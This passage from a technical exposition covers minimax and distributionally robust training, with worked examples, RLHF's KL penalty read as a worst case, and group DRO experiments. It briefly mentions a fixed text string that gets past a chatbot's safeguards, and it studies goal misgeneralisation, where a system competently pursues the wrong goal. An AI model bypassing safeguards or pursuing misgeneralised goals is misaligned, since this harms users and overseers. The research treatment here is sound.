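The missing definitions are harder to work around because more computation does not supply them. A verifier needs a definition of catastrophe, an estimator also needs a distribution of inputs, and latent adversarial training needs a limit on which internal states the adversary may create. Nobody has satisfactorily specified any of these for open-ended tasks. A developer who settles for a narrower guarantee still has to define what counts as unacceptable, but can choose which circumstances the guarantee covers.

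## Minimax training over a family of distributions

In minimax training, the developer decides how much the guarantee covers by choosing the family of distributions. Write ℓ(f, z) for the loss of model f on a case z, which is an input together with its correct answer, and 𝒬 for the family. The objective is

min over f of [ max over Q in 𝒬 of [ average of ℓ(f, z) over cases z drawn from Q ] ]

The quantity inside the outer brackets is the worst-case risk of f over 𝒬.

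If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk, and minimax training is ordinary learning. If 𝒬 contains every distribution, the worst-case risk equals the largest loss on any single input. It is at least that large because 𝒬 includes, for each input, a distribution that always produces it, and it cannot be larger because an average never exceeds the largest value in it. Minimax training then requires low loss on every input. Families between these extremes give guarantees of intermediate strength.

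### From Wald to distributionally robust optimisation

Abraham Wald brought the minimax objective into statistics in 1939 and built a general theory on it in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He treated a statistical problem as a game against nature, in which the statistician picks a rule for turning data into a decision, nature picks the true distribution, and the loss depends on both. A minimax rule minimizes the largest risk, or expected loss, over the distributions nature could pick.

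In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived a similar objective from people's preferences. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because it would have to be below one half to explain their choice when red wins and above one half to explain it when black wins. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that someone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if they had a set of distributions and ranked each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. This rule is the minimax objective with utilities in place of losses. If the set contains every possible mix of balls, a bet that pays 100 has a lowest expected payoff of 0 on the second urn and 50 on the first.

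Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies the objective to practical decisions. In the late 1950s Herbert Scarf asked how much stock a shop should order if it knows only the mean and variance of demand. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2025) traces DRO to Scarf and to a 2010 paper by Delage and Ye. Worst-case risk also arose separately in the theory of imprecise probability, which represents a person's beliefs by a set of distributions. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory's "upper expectation" of a loss is the worst-case risk in DRO, and uses this to carry methods from one field to the other.

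### An example with two distributions

Suppose a system has one adjustable setting θ between 0 and 1, and 95 percent of its training data comes from distribution A and 5 percent from distribution B. The loss is θ² on A and (1 − θ)² on B, so the best setting is 0 for A and 1 for B.

ERM minimises the average loss, 0.95θ² + 0.05(1 − θ)². Its slope, 1.9θ − 0.1(1 − θ), is zero at θ = 0.05. The loss there is 0.0025 on A and 0.9025 on B, which is close to the highest possible loss of 1. The average loss is still low because B is rare in the data.

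Minimax training over A and B minimises the larger of the two losses. Below θ = 0.5, the loss on B is larger and falls as θ rises; above 0.5, the loss on A is larger and rises with θ. The minimax setting is therefore 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 on both. This lowers the highest loss from 0.9025 to 0.25 but raises the average loss on the training data from 0.0475 to 0.25. That is a bad trade for a system that will only ever receive data from the training mix, but probably a good one for a system that might spend a month working entirely on B.

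The developer can also reach θ = 0.5 by ordinary training on a different mix. If B's share of the data is q, the average loss is lowest at θ = q, where it equals q(1 − q). This minimum is largest when q is one half, so the even mix is the hardest, and in this example ordinary training on it gives the same θ as minimax training.

The family can also be smaller. If B's share may rise to 20 percent but no further, the best setting is 0.2.

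| Family | θ | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mix only | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| Mixes with up to 20% B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| All mixes of A and B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A developer who only needs to keep the loss on B at or below some limit can minimise the average loss subject to that limit. For a limit of 0.5, θ is about 0.29 and the average loss is about 0.107, less than half the average loss under full minimax training.

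### Lists, reweightings and contamination

The simplest family is a finite list of distributions, such as one for the patients of each hospital that will use a classifier. A guarantee for the list also covers every mixture of its members, because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the members' risks. The second classifier in the introductory example had a risk of 0.025 at hospital A and 0.037 at hospital B, so its risk is at most 0.037 on any mixture of their patients.

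A developer without such a list can let the adversary reweight the training data, with a cap on the factor by which it can increase any case's probability. If the cap is 1/τ, the adversary does best by giving the highest losses their maximum weight, so the worst-case risk is the mean of the worst fraction τ of losses, which is the conditional value-at-risk from the first section. The table's row for up to 20 percent B corresponds to a cap of 4. At θ = 0.2, the worst quarter of the data consists of all of B, with a loss of 0.64, and some of A, with a loss of 0.04, for a mean loss of 0.16.

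Estimating such a mean takes more data than estimating an ordinary average, because only the worst cases count. In a PAC-Bayes bound that Atbir and colleagues quote from earlier work, τn replaces the sample size n, so with τ = 1 percent, 10,000 scans count as about 100. Their own bounds apply the cap to whole groups of cases and also limit how far the group weights may diverge overall from reference weights. The main bound becomes vacuous if every example forms its own group, so they prove a separate one for that case.

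Contamination, unlike reweighting, can introduce cases that the training distribution never produces. In this family, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, a fraction 1 − ε of cases come from the original distribution and the rest from anywhere. Chen and colleagues give its worst-case risk as

(1 − ε) × average loss + ε × highest possible loss

At hospital A, where the first classifier's average loss was 0.017 and the highest possible loss is 1, contamination of 1 percent raises the worst-case risk to 0.027. This bound covers images from scanners that nobody has built yet, as long as they make up no more than 1 percent of the total. If the loss has no upper limit, as with the logarithmic loss of language models, the worst-case risk is infinite, so the guarantee is useless. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using data to learn a region that contains most of the probability.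 They allow contamination only inside that region and separately bound the contribution of everything outside it.

### Kullback–Leibler balls

A cap treats every reweighting below it as equally plausible. Another option is to limit the total amount of reweighting with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which earlier measured how far training moves a distribution over networks from its prior. The family contains every Q whose divergence from the training distribution P is at most ρ. Its worst-case risk is

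min over λ > 0 of [ λρ + λ ln( average of e^(ℓ/λ) under P ) ]

This dual formula replaces a search over all distributions in the ball with a search over one number, λ, using an average that the developer can estimate from the training data. The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each case by a factor proportional to e^(ℓ/λ), so weight rises smoothly with loss instead of jumping to a cap. A small λ puts almost all the weight on the worst cases, and a large λ leaves the distribution nearly unchanged.

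In the two-distribution example, moving B's share from 5 to 20 percent requires a divergence of 0.14. A ball with ρ = 0.14 therefore gives θ = 0.2, the same setting as the cap of 4. The best λ is about 0.385, and the two terms of the formula are about 0.054 and 0.106, which add up to the worst-case risk of 0.16 found above. Moving B's share to one half requires a divergence of 0.83, so any ball with ρ of at least 0.83 gives θ = 0.5.

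Like a cap, a KL ball cannot give weight to cases that had probability zero, because the divergence would be infinite. When λ is small, the exponential also makes the average sensitive to a few very large losses, which a sample is most likely to miss.

### Wasserstein balls and their certificate

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses a family that does include unseen cases. The developer chooses a cost c(z, z₀) for changing case z₀ into case z, such as the squared distance between two images. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other. The family contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of P, so an adversary can change every image slightly or a few images a lot.

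This family also has a dual formula. Its worst-case risk is

min over γ ≥ 0 of [ γρ + average of φ(z₀) under P ]

φ(z₀) = max over z of [ ℓ(f, z) − γ c(z, z₀) ]

The number γ sets how heavily the adversary is penalized for moving an example farther from its original value. For each example, the adversary looks for the change that gives the largest increase in loss minus the penalty.

Suppose a case is a single number z, the loss is z² and averages 0.04 before any points move, and the size of a move from z₀ to z is (z − z₀)². If the average size can be at most ρ = 0.01, the best γ is 3. The adversary then moves every point from z₀ to 1.5z₀, and the average size reaches the limit at 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. The average loss becomes 2.25 × 0.04 = 0.09. The formula gives the same result, since γρ is 0.03 and the average of φ is 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06.

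If γ is below 1 in this example, the loss ℓ grows faster than the penalty γc, and the adversary gains without limit by moving further. Sinha and colleagues show more generally that if the slope of the loss changes gradually as the input changes, a large enough γ gives ℓ − γc a single peak, which hill climbing finds quickly. Their training method fixes γ in advance. For each training case it draws, it takes 15 uphill steps to find the adversary's change, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the changed case. This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM. The method needs networks with smooth units, because finding the worst change for ReLU networks is NP-hard.

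The certificate turns the dual formula into a bound on new data. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the training sample, every model f, budget ρ and price γ satisfy

worst-case risk ≤ γρ + average of φ on the training sample + error term

The developer can compute the first two terms if the penalty for perturbing the data is high enough. The error term shrinks like 1/√n, but it depends on the complexity of the model class, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too large for security-critical use. They omit it from their plots of the certificate. A developer can instead apply the dual formula to a test set to bound the damage the adversary could do by altering those particular test cases.

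On MNIST, networks trained this way correctly classified at least 99 percent of unaltered digits. With the penalty used in training, the single-peak condition held for 98 percent of training images. The method matched or beat other kinds of adversarial training against imperceptible changes but did worse against large ones. Resisting large changes requires a low penalty, which the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover.

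The radius ρ can sometimes be estimated from data. Lee and Raginsky, in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, prove generalisation bounds for minimax learning over these balls, and apply them to cases where unlabelled samples can be used to estimate the distance between the training distribution and the one in use. A hospital could supply such samples long before it had biopsy results. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses the same type of dual in its analysis of language model alignment.

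### Families made by transformations

Some shifts are awkward to describe as a distance between distributions. For example, rotating every photograph by 90 degrees changes most of the pixels, but a developer may still want the classifier to label the photographs correctly. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, define the family by a set of transformations. Each member is the training distribution with one transformation applied to all of its inputs and the labels unchanged.

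The attacker in this setting is weaker than in adversarial training, because it commits to a transformation before it sees the individual input. Montasser and colleagues point out that some real attacks work this way, such as a printed patch that fools an image classifier or a fixed string of text that gets past a chatbot's safeguards.

The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of the functions that apply a transformation and then a hypothesis. In the worst case, this is far higher than the VC dimension of the hypotheses alone. But if every transformation is linear, as rotations and shifts of an image are, and the network begins with an unrestricted linear layer, that layer can absorb the transformation. The combined functions then belong to the original class, so the guarantee requires no more data than ordinary learning.

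### A reward penalty as a worst case

Developers who use RLHF with its usual penalty for moving far from the original language model are already solving a minimax problem, although they describe it differently. Let π₀ be the original model, π the trained one, r the learned reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

average of r under π − β × KL divergence of π from π₀

This equals the lowest average reward that π could receive from any reward function r̃ in the set defined by

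average of e^((r − r̃)/β) under π₀ ≤ 1

The proof has two steps. For any difference g between reward functions, Jensen's inequality gives

average of g/β under π ≤ KL divergence + ln( average of e^(g/β) under π₀ )

If g is r − r̃ and r̃ is in the set, the logarithm is at most zero, so the average of r̃ under π is at least the penalised objective. The reward function r − β ln(π/π₀) is also in the set, and its average under π equals the penalised objective. RLHF with this penalty therefore chooses the policy with the best worst-case average reward over the set. The family here consists of reward functions instead of distributions of inputs.

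This shows which reward errors the penalty protects against. Suppose the original model gives one answer with probability p, and the trained model always gives it. If the answer's learned reward is r, the lowest reward in the set is r − β ln(1/p). When p is one in a million, this is r − 13.8β. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the penalty is 1.38, which is larger than any possible overrating. If β is 0.02, the penalty is 0.28, and a worthless answer with a learned reward of 1 still scores 0.72.

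The set allows the overrating of an answer to grow only with the logarithm of 1/p, but a reward model with a fixed average error can overrate a rare answer in proportion to 1/p. This helps explain how Fluri and colleagues could prove that RLHF remains unsafe for such models. Almost any penalty is the solution to some minimax problem, so a minimax reading doesn't count in a method's favour unless the set contains the errors that the reward model actually makes.

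### Training as a game

For a finite list of k distributions, a simple algorithm approaches the minimax value. It is a repeated game between a player who trains models and a player who assigns weights to the distributions. The weights start out equal. In each round:

1. The trainer fits a model to the mix of distributions given by the current weights.
2. The developer measures the model's loss on each distribution.
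3. The weight player multiplies each distribution's weight by e^(η × its loss), where η is a small positive number, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

After R rounds, the algorithm returns all R models, and the system picks one of them at random each time it is used.

In the two-distribution example, the trainer's best reply is always θ = q, where q is the weight on B. If we start from the training mix with η = 1, then in the first round the loss on B exceeds the loss on A by 0.9. The odds of B against A therefore rise by a factor of e^0.9, or about 2.5, and q rises from 0.05 to 0.11. Over the next five rounds, q rises to 0.22, 0.33, 0.41, 0.45 and 0.48, approaching the hardest mix.

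The general proof combines a fact about each player. Let V be the minimax value, the lowest worst-case risk that any single model achieves. The minimax model has risk at most V on every distribution, and therefore on every mix of them. The trainer finds the best model for the current mix, so that model's risk on the mix is also at most V.

The weight player faces the online-learning problem of the earlier section, with distributions in place of hypotheses and the aim of collecting high losses instead of avoiding them. With a well-chosen η, its average score is at most √(ln k / (2R)) below what it would have scored by putting all its weight on the single hardest distribution throughout. But its average score is at most V. The average loss of the R models on the hardest distribution is therefore at most

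V + √(ln k / (2R))

Montasser and colleagues prove a version for an imperfect trainer with only a finite sample. They use 8 ln k / ε² rounds to come within ε of V. This reduces the square-root term to ε/4 and leaves the rest of ε for training and sampling errors. For ε = 0.1, this is about 555 rounds with two distributions and 3,700 with a hundred.

### What convexity and strong training contribute

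The proof covers a random choice among the models, which can differ greatly from a single good model. Suppose θ can only be 0 or 1, and each setting has a loss of 0 on one distribution and 1 on the other, with the two settings failing on different distributions. Then V is 1. Choosing between the settings at random gives an expected loss of 0.5 on both distributions, which is below V, but the setting chosen each time still has a loss of 1 on one of them.

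If all settings between 0 and 1 are available and the loss is convex, the developer can average the settings instead of choosing one at random, because the loss at an average of two settings is never higher than the average of their losses. Averaging 0 and 1 gives θ = 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 on both distributions. But the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, and averaging the weights of two separately trained networks can produce a network that is worse than either. The developer then has to choose at random, which gives only a weak guarantee when a single error can be irreversible. An ensemble may have a low expected loss on every distribution even if one in a hundred of its models deletes the patient records.

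The other requirement is a training procedure, called an oracle, that finds a nearly optimal model for every mix the weight player might choose. Gradient descent provides one for convex problems. For deep networks, its existence is an assumption, and a strong one, because the model must be nearly optimal in risk and not only in training loss. Training thousands of large networks to completion would take too much compute, so practical versions run one or a few training steps between weight updates. The proof above does not cover this shortcut for deep networks.

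The list of distributions also has to be finite. Montasser and colleagues show why with a simple example. The only training input is the number 5, labeled "negative", and the infinitely many transformations add 1, 2, 3 and so on. A trainer that uses any finite number of these could return a rule that labels numbers negative up to the largest one it trained on and positive beyond that. The rule makes no errors in training but is wrong on infinitely many members of the family.

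### How much data k distributions need

Learning a single distribution to within ε of the best achievable risk takes about d/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class. Repeating this for each of k distributions would take dk/ε². Multi-distribution learning asks for one model that comes within ε of the minimax value, and whether it can be cheaper was an open problem at a learning-theory conference in 2023. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, solved it with an algorithm that needs about

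(d + k) / ε²

examples, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the known lower bound. With d = 10,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 4 million examples instead of 400 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

All the distributions use the same hypothesis class, so the d/ε² examples for learning are needed only once, for the mix, rather than for each distribution. Each distribution then needs only about 1/ε² examples of its own to measure its loss and set its weight. This is hard to achieve because the mix changes in every round. An earlier method needed d/ε⁴ examples for the learning part, which here would be 1.6 billion. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by reusing examples across rounds and showing that the weights do not change enough to invalidate the reuse. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) independently reached almost the same number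 of examples at about the same time, but its algorithm takes exponentially long to run.

The result holds only if the algorithm can choose which distribution to sample next as it learns, because nobody knows in advance which ones will be hard. It doesn't cover training on a fixed dataset with the same number of scans from each hospital. The output is again a random choice among models. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the developer requires one fixed hypothesis from the class, some problems need on the order of dk/ε² examples, which eliminates the saving. This is a drawback for safety, since a fixed model is easier to inspect and verify than a random one.

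The saving can also be smaller on easier problems. A single distribution needs only about d/ε examples if the label noise is bounded, meaning that for every input the more likely label is right with a probability clearly above one half. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026) proves that k distributions can still require on the order of k × min(1/ε², d/ε) additional examples. For d = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and k = 1,000, a single distribution needs about 1 million examples, and covering all 1,000 can require about 10 million more.

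None of these totals is a practical estimate for deep networks. For a network only 5 layers deep and 1,024 units wide, the VC bound in the second section corresponds to a d of about 26 million. Dividing that by ε² gives over 10 billion examples at ε = 0.05. Comparing the totals is still useful because, in principle, adding another hospital to the list can require far fewer examples than learning from scratch at that hospital.

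### When the highest risk is a poor target

Minimax training considers only the worst-case error, so a single distribution on which every predictor does badly can determine the result. Montasser and colleagues give an example with three predictors and three distributions. The first predictor has error rates of 1, 1 and 49 percent, the second 1, 49 and 49 percent, and the third 49 percent on every distribution. All three have the same worst-case risk, so minimax training may return the third, which is nearly useless everywhere. For such families, they propose instead finding a predictor with low error on as many of the distributions as possible.

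A similar problem arises when some distributions are noisier than others. If careless record-keeping at hospital B keeps every classifier's risk there at 0.2 or above, reducing the risk at hospital A below 0.2 does not improve the minimax objective, even if 0.01 is achievable. One remedy is to minimise the highest regret, where regret here means the risk on a distribution minus the lowest risk that any model achieves on it. A risk of 0.2 is then a regret of 0 at B but 0.19 at A. The developer has to estimate the lowest achievable risk for every distribution in the family, which may take a separate training run for each.

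The difficulty largely disappears if the loss measures only unacceptable behaviour. A computer agent that calls an engineer whenever it is in doubt causes no catastrophes on any distribution, so the lowest achievable risk is 0 everywhere and regret equals risk. Only the ordinary average loss can favour a more helpful agent, so the developer needs to minimise that average while keeping the highest risk of catastrophe over the family below a set limit. The worked example set the same kind of limit on B's loss.

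### Versions of the objective in alignment research

At least one AI safety proposal states the minimax objective almost exactly. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the abstract of a $255,160 grant to Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, for work on predictable AI. Liang proposed using minimax optimisation to learn models suitable for any target distribution within a "safe" family. The abstract describes this idea in one sentence and does not formally define the family. Liang also proposed testing during use whether the assumptions still hold and switching to a fallback if they do not, a safeguard that the objective itself lacks. The two publications listed for the grant concern systems that abstain when unsure and ways of estimating risk without labels.

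*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) develops the regret version for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. This is a malign failure in Christiano's sense. In the paper's example, a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Going to the corner earns almost the same reward in training as going to the cheese, because the two differ only in the rare mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

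They prove that ordinary training permits the wrong goal and minimax regret training does not. Suppose the total reward in each maze is between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training mazes have the cheese somewhere other than the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner then gets an average reward at most α below the best possible. If α is at most ε, ordinary training that stops within ε of the best possible average may produce this mouse. With minimax regret training, the lowest achievable maximum regret is 0, because a mouse that can see the maze could in principle act optimally in every maze. Any mouse within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every distribution of mazes, including one in which the cheese is never in the corner.

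Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this on neural networks in three grid worlds. With ordinary training, the networks learned the wrong goal in two of the worlds unless about 10 percent of the training levels distinguished the goals. In the third, 1 percent was enough. In the minimax methods, an adversary stored high-regret levels and the networks trained on them repeatedly. The best combination learned the right goal for every positive α they tried, down to 1 in 100,000. But it relied on a program that calculated the highest possible reward in each level. When the adversary estimated this from experience instead, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the most complex world. The theorem and the experiments also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, where a real reward model is most likely to be wrong.

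The study supports using regret instead of the lowest reward. If the family contains a maze in which the mouse cannot reach the cheese, every mouse has a lowest reward of 0, so all mice score the same on that objective. Their regret in that maze is also 0, so the maze does not affect minimax regret.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes what people want from a system as a large collection of requirements. Each consists of a loss function, a distribution and a threshold that the average loss must not exceed. For a self-driving car, one requirement might concern ordinary roads and another the probability of a collision in hazardous situations. Driving better than required on ordinary roads cannot make up for failing in hazardous situations, whereas it could if training minimised a single average.

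They train with the reweighting game, raising the weights of requirements with losses high above their thresholds. Their theorem assumes that some model meets every requirement with room to spare, and that the training oracle comes close enough to the best model for each mix to preserve a margin ρ. The random ensemble then meets all n training requirements, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

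32 ln((n + 1)/δ) / ρ²

rounds. For 1,000 requirements, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 32,000 rounds, each of which trains a model.

For requirements outside the training set, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua pursue a weaker goal than minimax. They treat the training requirements as a random sample from a larger population and try to minimise the fraction of that population that the system violates. It is an open question when training will make this fraction small, but checking it for a finished model is comparatively easy. If the model passes 600 newly drawn requirements, with 139 fresh examples for each, the developer can reject at the 5 percent level the possibility that it violates more than 1 percent of requirements by more than 0.05. These sample sizes do not depend on the size of the network. However, the test does not limit how serious the violations in the remaining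 1 percent can be, so a developer worried about a particular requirement has to include it in the family explicitly.

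## What happens when deep networks are trained this way

The proof for the reweighting game assumes a trainer that finds a nearly optimal model for every mix of distributions. Nobody has shown that deep learning provides one, so experiments are needed to find out whether minimax training helps deep networks. Most of the experiments concern spurious correlations, patterns that predict the label in most of the training data but have nothing to do with the right answer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions networks that were trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on hospital-specific metal tokens. Such a network can have a low average error and still fail on most patients for whom the pattern does not hold.

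### Group DRO on three data sets

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested group DRO, which is minimax training over a finite list of groups and all their mixtures. The paper used three data sets, each with a known shortcut, and defined one group for each combination of label and shortcut.

| Data set | Task | Shortcut | Training examples | Smallest group |
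|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair? | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Words such as "never" and "nobody" | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs with such a word in which one sentence follows from the other |

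Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto other backgrounds, so that the background matched the bird in 95 percent of the training images. Group DRO requires the group of every training example, but the trained network does not take the group as input.

They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, and BERT, a language model. The table gives each network's accuracy on new data, both on average and for the group on which it did worst.

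| Training | Data set | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Standard settings | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Standard settings | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Strong weight penalty | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
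| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

With standard settings, group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points but made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. It helped much more when early stopping or a stronger penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. The penalty was 1,000 times the usual strength for CelebA and 10,000 times for Waterbirds. Of the two methods, only early stopping helped BERT.

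### Why a perfect fit defeats the minimax objective

With standard settings, both methods produced networks that classified at least 99 percent of the training examples in every group correctly. If the loss on every training example is almost zero, the highest average training loss of any group is also almost zero. The ERM network is therefore close to optimal for the minimax objective, and reweighting the groups barely changes the total loss.

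The worst group's accuracy on new data then depends on its own generalisation gap. For the CelebA network trained by ERM, accuracy was about 5 points lower on test data than on training data on average, but 59 points lower for the worst group. That group was blond men, and a network can memorise the 1,387 in the training set without learning to recognise others.

With a strong penalty, the network can no longer fit every training example, and the two objectives lead it to misclassify different ones. Misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land would raise the average training error by only 1.2 percentage points, so fitting them does little to improve the ERM objective. On Waterbirds, the strongly penalised ERM network got only 35.7 percent of its worst training group right, while group DRO with the same penalty got 97.5 percent. The penalty also shrank the generalisation gaps, so most of group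 DRO's advantage in training carried over to new images. Without the minimax objective, the strong penalty reduced worst-group accuracy on new images from 60.0 to 21.3 percent.

Small groups still had larger gaps. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group, but by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore changed the objective to

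min over f of [ max over groups g of ( training loss of f on g + C/√n_g ) ]

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that they chose using validation data. The extra term has the same 1/√n form as the gap in the PAC bound. With C = 2, it adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest Waterbirds group and 0.03 to that of the largest, so training works harder on the smallest. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent. On CelebA, the worst group gained only 1.1 points.

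Much of the benefit on the two image data sets is available without a minimax objective. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks by sampling every group equally often, and tuned all the methods in the same way. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7 percent with ERM, 88.0 with equal sampling and 91.4 with group DRO. On CelebA it was 47.8, 83.3 and 88.9 percent. But some groups are harder to fit than others, and this can't be determined from their size. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached only 64.8 percent, slightly below ERM's 66.4, while group DRO reached 77.7.

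In a convex problem, training with some fixed set of weights always produces the minimax model, as the even mix did in the example with two distributions. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex problem in which the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but training with any fixed weights gives 1.0. Even in convex problems, finding the right weights is as hard as solving the minimax problem. Group DRO adjusts the weights during training, and this added less than 5 percent to the running time.

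### Two ways to end up with the ordinary classifier

Two theoretical results explain when minimax training reproduces ERM. The causes differ between the two cases, so a remedy for one may not help with the other.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied families such as Kullback–Leibler balls, in which the adversary can reweight every case separately. Under zero-one loss, every error has the same loss of 1, so the adversary shifts as much probability as it can onto the errors. The amount it can shift depends only on how common they are. In a ball with ρ = 0.14, it can raise an error rate of 2 percent to about 13 percent, and one of 5 percent to 20 percent. As long as the worst-case error is below 1, a classifier with lower ordinary error also has lower worst-case error, so minimising one minimises the other.

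This holds even with unlimited data. It also means a classifier whose errors all fall on one hospital's patients gets the same worst-case score as one with the same number of errors spread over all hospitals.

Developers usually train with a smoother loss because zero-one loss is hard to optimise. Hu and colleagues prove that if the true distribution is known and the hypothesis class contains every function, minimax training with common classification losses has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. They also prove that, for finite data and classifiers with a single output score, including deep networks, minimax training can settle only at points where ERM with a steeper loss can also settle. A steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled examples, but does not make the classifier robust to distribution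 shift.

The equivalence no longer holds if the adversary must give every case in a group the same weight. Hu and colleagues compared this version with the unrestricted one, using linear classifiers on eight data sets and allowing class proportions to shift. On a letter-recognition task, the worst-case error was 36.6 percent for ERM, 34.7 percent for unrestricted reweighting and 22.5 percent for reweighting whole groups. The grouped method had a higher ordinary error than ERM, 19.3 percent compared with 14.3 percent. Grouping lowered the worst-case error on every data set except one of satellite images, where it matched ERM.

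Grouping does not prevent the problem that Sagawa and colleagues found in networks that fit all the training data. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) analysed this problem for every method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, even if the weights change during training. Group DRO is one such method.

Giving a training example more importance can change how quickly a model fits it without changing the weights the model ends with. A linear model with three weights and two training examples shows this. The inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the right answers are 1 and 2, and the loss is the squared error. Training starts with all weights at zero, and each step adds a multiple of each input to the weights. The second and third weights therefore stay equal, and the only such weights that fit both examples are (1, 1,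 1). Giving the second example 100 times as much importance makes the model fit it sooner, but training still ends at (1, 1, 1). The weights (1, 2, 0) also fit both examples and give a different answer for the input (0, 1, 0), but training cannot reach them under any reweighting.

Zhai and colleagues checked this by training a linear model with 784 weights on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same weights. They still did so with a small penalty on large weights, but not when the penalty was large enough to prevent a perfect fit.

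They extend the result to very wide, fully connected networks trained with squared error and a small learning rate. If the importance weight of every example settles at a positive value and training continues indefinitely, the difference between the outputs of the reweighted network and the ERM network on any given input shrinks to zero as the width grows. If a penalty on the network's weights still allows the training loss to fall below ε, the predictions differ by at most a constant times √ε in the limit of large width. For classification with the logarithmic loss, they prove that linear models converge to the same boundary whatever the importance weights. Their corresponding result for wide networks requires a penalty on the network's weights.

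These conditions are strict. Such wide networks learn in a simplified way that may not be typical of ordinary networks, and nobody trains for an infinite time. The 17-point gain on Waterbirds with standard settings shows that the theorem's conclusion doesn't always hold for real networks, even when they fit the training data. Still, the theorem explains why early stopping and strong penalties matter so much. It also shows that the final network depends on the training examples, the starting weights and the loss function, so Zhai and colleagues propose using more data, starting from a better pretrained model, or choosing a loss that requires larger margins for small groups.

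### Tests on unseen domains

Group DRO covers mixtures of the groups in its training data. Data from a hospital that supplied none for training may lie outside this family, and the problem of performing well on such data is called domain generalisation. Researchers proposed many specialised methods for it in the 2010s, but they used different networks and ways of choosing settings, so their results were hard to compare.

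Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) built a common test called DomainBed, with seven image data sets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They left out one domain at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the missing one. They compared nine methods, with 20 random choices of settings for each, and repeated everything three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

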